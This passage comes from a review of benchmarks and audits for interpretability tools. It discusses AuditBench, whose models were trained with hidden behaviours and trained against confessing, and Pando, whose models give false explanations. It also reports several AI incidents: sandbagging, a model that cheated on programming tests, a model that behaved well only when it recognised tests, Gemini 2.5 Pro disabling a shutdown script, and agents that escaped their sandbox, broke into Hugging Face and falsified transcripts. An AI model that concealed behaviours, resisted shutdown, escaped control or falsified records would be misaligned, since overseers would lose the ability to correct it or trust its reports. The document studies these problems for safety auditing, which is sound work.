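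In a later game with a different result, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access, meaning they saw only a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough. Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the original game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents, but they still used a single model.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They instilled the behaviour with either chats that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents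 that describe it. They then trained the model against confessing with either examples of evasive answers or a stronger method, called KTO, that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them described it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making 896 runs per tool.

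| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply. The helper was another language model that wrote varied prompts for the tool. The three best tools were all black-box, and they were useful only with this help.

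The five white-box tools, which use the model's activations, were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering, one of the five, fell 11 points below ordinary chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models given the stronger concealment training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

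How the researchers instilled the behaviour also had a large effect. Text completion with a helper succeeded 87% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 83% of the time on those with the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58%, so its average on chat-trained models must have been about 31%. A model trained on documents is likely to reproduce them when asked to write one, which means that much of the tool's lead comes from how the researchers trained the models. On the hardest type, chat-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

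White-box tools were more helpful in some individual cases, but they were not the only tools that helped. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using an SAE, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

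An informative tool can also fail to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A low score can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent could not use the tool's findings. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

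### Pando and the black-box transcript

Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to discover that a model recommends only cheap cars. If asking the model would have revealed the same thing, the auditor did not need to look inside it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. An interpretability tool should get credit only for what it adds to the black-box transcript, which is the record of the model's inputs and outputs.

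They express this as a bound on how much a tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the transcript, V is any explanation the model gives of its own decisions, and W is the tool's output. X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0, the tool cannot improve this accuracy. If I is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the gain in accuracy is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The gain is never negative because the best possible predictor would ignore a useless tool. Real agents can do worse with a tool, as the honesty steering in *AuditBench* showed.

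Zhong and colleagues controlled what the transcript reveals by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy. Each input lists ten fields, such as a car's colour and price. Each model learned a different decision tree, a set of nested questions about one to four of the fields. In a tree of depth two, the first question might be whether the price is low, and the next whether the colour is red.

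A third of the models also learned to state the real reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give confident but false reasons that mention only irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. An agent saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with one tool's output for those inputs, and predicted the model's answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from the examples, and GPT-4.1 applied it. These are the average accuracies, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way:

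| Information added to the ten examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

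When the model's explanation of its behavior was true, reading it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, plain gradients and RelP, the refined gradient method that also did well on MIB, added about three to five points. The other white-box tools did not reliably improve on the ten examples.

To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the fields. For RelP, whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores beyond what the field's identity and value explained. For the logit lens, this figure was 2%, while the field's identity explained 47% of the variation. The logit lens therefore mostly showed that the model had registered the price, regardless of the price's effect on the decision.

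In the models without explanations, RelP raised the score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points but prediction accuracy by only 4.7. Knowing the fields is not enough to predict the answers, because a tree of depth four contains 15 questions, each with its own threshold or category. At that depth, every method had an accuracy between 57% and 61%, while always giving the more common answer would score 50% to 60%.

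One of the paper's simplest baselines weakens the case for looking inside the model. A program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. It used no activations, but it had the advantage of being built on the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree. With false explanations, it scored only 0.2 points below RelP. An auditor who correctly guesses the general form of a rule may gain about as much as one with the best white-box tool.

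The agents in this test also could not choose their inputs. An auditor who could choose them would be able to change one field at a time and see whether the answer changed, which would give some of the same information as RelP. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose queries as a next step. They find the failures worrying because the setting is easy, with ten labelled fields and a known kind of rule.

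### The case for judging methods by tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards that goal.

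Their main example is their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features. They succeeded, but could not say how low the error had to be before an SAE was useful, or how much a small improvement mattered. They learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs did poorly. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, including a model's hidden goal.

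The tasks don't have to be practical. An auditing game counts, and so does using an explanation to predict something new and then checking the prediction. Nanda and colleagues warn against fitting a method too closely to its task. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically.

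They also recommend trying the simplest method first. When they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need white-box methods.

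One commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so a field that demands measurable results may miss its most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. The disagreement is partly about when to test findings. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Nanda and colleagues consider unusually successful at exploratory work, uses tasks mainly to check a finding at the end and is wary of letting them direct the research.

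### Investigations of real models

Nanda and colleagues' leading example of a practical success is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model often behaved well because it recognised the tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The rate in ordinary use may differ from 8%, since the vector only partly removed the awareness and steering can have other effects. Steering with an unrelated vector of the same strength, as a comparison, can help separate the effect of reduced awareness from these other effects.

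*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During the audit, some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not said so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines.

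In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted over the previous year from trying to fully explain networks to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. His team has contributed to several such investigations.

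At least one major investigation appears to have been done without interpretability methods. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched OpenAI's 51-page report and a 91-page report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found no occurrence of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

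A word search cannot rule out work that the reports left out. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which limited what any tool could have done. OpenAI concluded that its monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. For this incident, the published evidence supports monitoring text, and white-box methods remain untested.

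Real investigations test a tool in actual use, but they provide weaker measurements because they have no answer key and researchers seldom have a second team investigate the same incident without the tool. Independent methods can support a finding, as in the Opus 4.6 audit, but they do not show what the tool missed or how much longer the investigation would have taken without it.

### Useful tools, false explanations and planted behaviours

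A tool can lead someone to the right answer with a false explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could contain an invented thought that happens to lead an auditor to the right prompt, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count this as a success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this criticism of the tool and argues more generally that judging interpretability against black-box baselines favours methods that win the comparison over those that produce understanding.

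That is a good reason to score the explanation separately, which some benchmarks can do. *Pando* checks both whether the agent predicted the answers and whether it named the fields in the real rule. Someone who only needs to find a fault may accept a wrong explanation that leads them to it, because they can confirm the fault by testing the model's behaviour. But an auditor who claims that the fault is absent has no behaviour to confirm and has to trust the tool.

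Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Some methods take advantage of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original model, and found that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. An auditor has no such comparison if the behaviour was already in the original. Failure on planted behaviours is still informative, although a tool designed for more diffuse changes could do badly on these tests and well in practice.

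The scores also need controls. In *AuditBench*, one control would be an agent that makes ten guesses from a list of common worries without speaking to the model. It would sometimes be right about flattery or self-promotion. Another control would give the agent a tool's output from a model without the hidden behaviour. If the agent did as well with that output, the improvement would have come from the extra prompting and not from the activations.

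Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. The 16 runs on each *AuditBench* model reduce the noise from the agent's choices, but there are still only 14 behaviours. Within one type of model, a tool that took a single behaviour from never found to always found would raise the success rate by 7 points, about the average gain of the five white-box tools in their best condition. To judge whether a tool would help with a new behaviour, researchers need error bars that treat the behaviours, not the runs, as the sample. In *Pando*, where every tool analysed the same models and examples, an interval for the difference between two tools would be more informative than a separate interval for each.

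## How a benchmark can be checked, and what a study should report

Researchers can test a benchmark, like any measuring instrument, before they rely on its scores. Good methods should score above random ones, and repeated measurements should give similar results. The benchmark should agree with other measures of the same thing, and high scores should predict success at tasks people care about. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies several of these checks to six measures from SAEBench, the suite for comparing sparse autoencoders.

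### Telling good methods from bad ones

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin used artificial activations, each built from a few directions in a known set of 16,384. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and calculated how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. He then ranked the SAEs by this match and by artificial versions of three SAEBench measures. The rank correlation between two rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

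Sparse probing did fairly well. It tests how accurately a few SAE features predict a property, in this case whether a known direction was active. With four features, its correlation with the true match was 0.76. For rarer directions that the SAEs probably had no room to learn, the correlation was 0.23, and a low figure is desirable there.

SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test, which uses a classifier that guesses professions partly from gender, did badly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions when Chanin switched off 10 SAE features, but −0.64 when he switched off 500. Better SAEs therefore tended to score worse with 500 switched off. Even with 10, an SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class harms a probe for that class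 more than probes for related classes. With 10 features switched off, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions.

On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when Chanin switched off 500 features. This suggests a fault in the measures but doesn't prove one, since an SAE could get better at reconstructing activations while getting worse at separating concepts. The perfect SAE's low score is stronger evidence, although it comes from artificial data, and the results for spurious correlation removal varied a lot between versions of that data. Chanin recommends using neither measure.

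### Whether a score is repeatable

Chanin also ran each measure five times on one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two single-run scores need to differ by about 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.9s, before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. (The 2.78 is the cut-off for an estimate from five runs.)

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
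|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. The other three are precise enough to separate very different SAEs, but researchers usually compare similar ones. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant won with each seed, so someone who trained each variant only once could have reported a winner that was due to the seed.

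In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested automatic labels for features by varying the source of the text, the sample of passages, the language model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When they changed only the sample of passages, the figure was between −0.08 and 0.35, depending on the model and the scoring test. On three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another only about as much as expected by chance.

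Chanin's small standard deviation for automatic labels is compatible with this, because Chanin measured an average over many features, in which much of the sampling noise cancels out. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that averages were fairly stable under most conditions. An average label score can therefore be repeatable even if a single feature's score is not, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick features for steering. Averages still shift with the source of the text. On Pythia 160M, the average for one test ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four sources, so comparing papers that used different texts could easily mislead.

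### Whether measures agree

Measures need to agree only if they are meant to measure the same thing. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, so MAttr's first place on CPR and poor CMD score do not contradict each other. A leaderboard could show the difference more clearly by splitting CPR into the area below a faithfulness of 1 and the area above it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this and found that most of MAttr's lead came from the area above 1.

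SAEBench's measures are all supposed to reflect the quality of an SAE. Chanin found that the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones, so which of the similar SAEs came first depended largely on the measure. Four SAEs are too few for precise figures, but someone choosing between similar designs should not rely on a single measure.

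Agreement with an existing benchmark is also weak evidence if nobody has validated the existing one. *CE-Bench* (2025) introduced a benchmark for SAEs and judged it by how well its rankings matched SAEBench's, which it treated as ground truth. A match would be useful if the new benchmark took fewer resources to run, but it could also mean that both have the same faults.

MIB's own results allow a similar check on circuit searches. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known indirect object circuit and measured how well each method ranked its connections, using the area under the ROC curve. They also calculated each method's CMD on ordinary models. These are some of the results for the indirect object task:

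| Method | Known circuit, ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
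| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Attribution patching found the known circuit slightly better with average activations than with altered prompts, but using average activations made its CMD on GPT-2 Small far worse. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Across the ten search methods, the rank correlation between success on the known circuit and success on CMD is about 0 for GPT-2 Small and 0.65 for Qwen. With only ten methods, a correlation at least as far from 0 as Qwen's would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

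This is a reason not to rely on either measure alone, but it does not refute CMD. The known circuit is in a different network from GPT-2 Small, and a method may suit one network better than the other. The gap between 0.78 and 0.73 also comes from a single network. MIB tests every circuit by inserting activations from altered prompts, which favours searches that also used them. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, and add that altered prompts more precisely isolate the distinction the task is about. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain why it did badly in some cases.

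A better check would calculate CMD on the network with the known circuit, using several kinds of ablation. If the measures still disagreed, the difference between networks could not be the reason. In a related experiment, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited reference circuits to create rivals of the same size, then compared their faithfulness scores with how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on held-out data. Some rivals scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism but reproduced substantially less of the behaviour. These reversals occurred even when both tests used activations from other prompts, so mean and zero ablation were not the only cause. Because the experiment supplied the circuits, the errors came from the scoring, not from a search method. Edited circuits can show that such errors are possible, but not how often they affect the circuits that search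 methods find.

A study can report several scores instead of one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates a circuit in six ways and gives separate results for different kinds of ablation. This makes circuits harder to rank, but readers can see whether a circuit does well only under one kind of test.

### Whether scores predict practical success

No study described here correlates methods' scores on MIB or SAEBench with their success in audits. Two methods that appear in both kinds of test give a rough indication. RelP did well on both MIB and *Pando*. SAE features did no better than neurons on MIB's variable track, added nothing reliable on *Pando* and gave little benefit on *AuditBench*. Each method's results were consistent across the tests, but two methods are far too few to establish that one benchmark predicts another.

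Sheshadri and colleagues found that even a test designed for the same purpose as an audit can be a poor guide to audit results. Full audits took too many resources to run on every version of a tool, so the researchers instead tested whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well in these standalone tests but did not help the investigating agent. A study of whether a benchmark predicts audit results would therefore need to run the same methods through the benchmark and through complete audits, with enough methods to estimate the correlation reliably.

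### Tuning to the test

A benchmark loses value as people adapt their methods to it, since repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that succeed only on those tasks. MIB reduces this risk by using private test sets and including two little-studied tasks.

A private test does not stop someone from exploiting the score itself, because training like MAttr's raises CPR on any set of prompts. Repeated submissions can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose 20 methods each have a true accuracy of 75% and are tested on 50 questions. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so if the methods' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 86% on average. Limiting submissions would help, as would a second private set that the organisers use only once.

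A related problem with *AuditBench* is that its reported results appear to include the 12 models, out of 56, that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools. These 12 cover six of the 14 behaviours, and all had the weaker training against confessing. White-box tools showed a clear average gain only on document-trained models with this weaker training, and six of the 14 models in that group were development models. Recalculating the gain on the other eight would show how much of it depends on tuning the tools on those six.

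### What the indirect object study would have had to report

A reliable benchmark helps people compare methods, but readers also need enough information to judge an individual study. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 set out what a study should report. The indirect object study is a good test case for them because later researchers have found many of its weaknesses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers begin by stating the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, their questions, the explanations they allow and their measure of error, though not necessarily in the paper's notation. Wang and colleagues' paper already includes most of this. Their inputs were sentences from 15 templates, their explanations were sets of attention heads, and their error was the gap of 0.46 in the average logit difference. Their abstract describes how GPT-2 Small does the task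 in general, so the larger change would have been to limit that claim to the templates or say what justified extending it.

Lin and Liu focus on causal claims. A paper's abstract should say whether its claim is causal and name the method that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons for believing each one and a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it. The paper should also explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the indirect object study, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

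- The circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task.
- Patching does not activate other pathways.
- The logit difference captures the behaviour that matters.

They would require tests of the first two. Wang and colleagues' completeness check was already relevant to the first, and under the rule they would have had to explain what the check's failures meant for their claim. Lin and Liu also fault them for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, but that paper appeared a year after theirs. Authors can list only the assumptions they have thought of, so a list in the original paper might not have included this one.

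*Dead Salmons* also calls for reporting uncertainty and comparing results with null models. Wang and colleagues could generate as many sentences as they liked from their 15 templates, so an error bar that treated each sentence as independent would have been very narrow. Resampling the templates would have better shown how much the 87% might change with new wording. A network with random weights would have been a poor null model, because it has no consistent preference for the right name, so the circuit would have had nothing to reproduce. Random circuits from the trained model, which Shi and colleagues used two years later, are more suitable.

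Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, would require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active for these doctors could represent doctors or men, and more text of the same kind would not show which. A researcher can test the two interpretations by giving the model a female doctor and a male teacher, since the neuron should be active for the first if it represents doctors and for the second if it represents men.

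The indirect object study predicted that repeating both names would cause errors, and the error rate rose to 23%. But a model that simply dropped every repeated name should have been wrong about half the time. If the researchers had predicted a specific error rate in advance, the data they already had would have shown that the algorithm was incomplete.

Lee and colleagues also rated four families of methods and concluded that none yet meets all three standards. They rated SAEs as not reproducible and attention maps as failing all three standards, while probing passed on reproducibility and received "maybe" for the other two. The ratings are broad judgements about whole families and leave out activation patching and circuits. The standards are more useful for judging a particular claim, since even probing studies can differ in whether they make a testable prediction.

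### Reproducing and correcting the study later

Shared software makes experiments easier to repeat. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that divides an experiment into steps such as recording activations, patching and scoring. Each step specifies its inputs and outputs, so the software can detect a missing input before running the step. The steps also use a common naming system for components, which reduces the need to translate between libraries.

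They used it to repeat parts of the indirect object study. The three main Name Mover Heads again had the strongest positive effects on the right answer, and two Negative Name Mover Heads had the strongest opposite effects. The result for the S-Inhibition Heads held only in part. Patching their influence on where the Name Mover Heads attend reduced the logit difference through two of those three heads, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and altered prompts, but raised it by 4.9% through the third. They did not repeat the test that produced the 87%.

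Bayat Makou and colleagues' second case study was on directions that separate true from false statements in a Llama 2 model. Their main intervention scores were within 0.03 of the published ones. These examples show that such experiments can be written in the software. The team did not measure whether the software saves researchers time or prevents mistakes.

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers would turn recurring lessons from replications and criticisms into guidelines that anyone could challenge. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would flag the claims that relied on it and alert anyone following those claims. The page for the indirect object study could then link the 87% figure to Miller and colleagues' rescoring, and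 the three-step algorithm to Nainani and colleagues' results on longer passages.

This proposal deals best of the four with problems nobody could have anticipated in 2022. It is also the hardest to put into practice, because it depends on many people doing work that currently earns little credit. Lan and colleagues suggest keeping public records of each person's reviews and partial results as an incentive, but they had not yet recruited users to try the system.

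### Cost and false assurance

*Dead Salmons* argues that good reporting need not take much computation. Researchers can resample results they have already stored, and some null models require no retraining. This is true for many probes, but a full patching experiment takes more computation. If researchers patch every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts, for instance, repeating this on 20 null models would take another 2.88 million runs. Manual work is harder to repeat. Wang and colleagues, who searched for heads largely by hand, could not have repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets. They could have resampled the final score, but that would have left out the uncertainty about which heads they chose.

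Barez and colleagues propose a more demanding protocol that assesses five things: how well a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, stability, causal evidence and usefulness to people. They acknowledge that assessing all five could take too many resources in large studies, that pass marks may be arbitrary and that other measures may suit some cases better.

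A fixed pass mark can mislead, as the necessity measure used by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows. It is the share of performance lost when researchers ablate a component. When they ablated the three main Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so the necessity score is 1 − 3.520/3.484, or about −0.01. The score does not account for the backup heads, so a reviewer with a checklist might wrongly conclude that the Name Mover Heads do nothing.

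A study can also pass a checklist without being sound. Lan and colleagues warn that guidelines can create a false sense of rigour and want them to be one part of a wider assessment. Lin and Liu concede that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that each assumption comes with a real test or a finding that would count against it. Their rule also applies only to causal language, so an author could avoid it by calling a circuit "associated with" a behaviour, and readers might still take the circuit to be the mechanism.

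### Exploratory work

*Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory studies, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Someone who notices that a few attention heads attend to repeated names should be able to publish that observation without testing it against 100 null models, as long as the paper does not present it as an established result.

Many projects explore first and test later, and the two stages need different data. Psychologists responded to replication problems partly with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before running the test. Wang and colleagues could have used some templates to find the circuit, then published the list of heads, the predicted error rates and the type of ablation before testing the circuit on other templates. They could still have explored freely, and readers would have known which results came from a test that the circuit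 could have failed.
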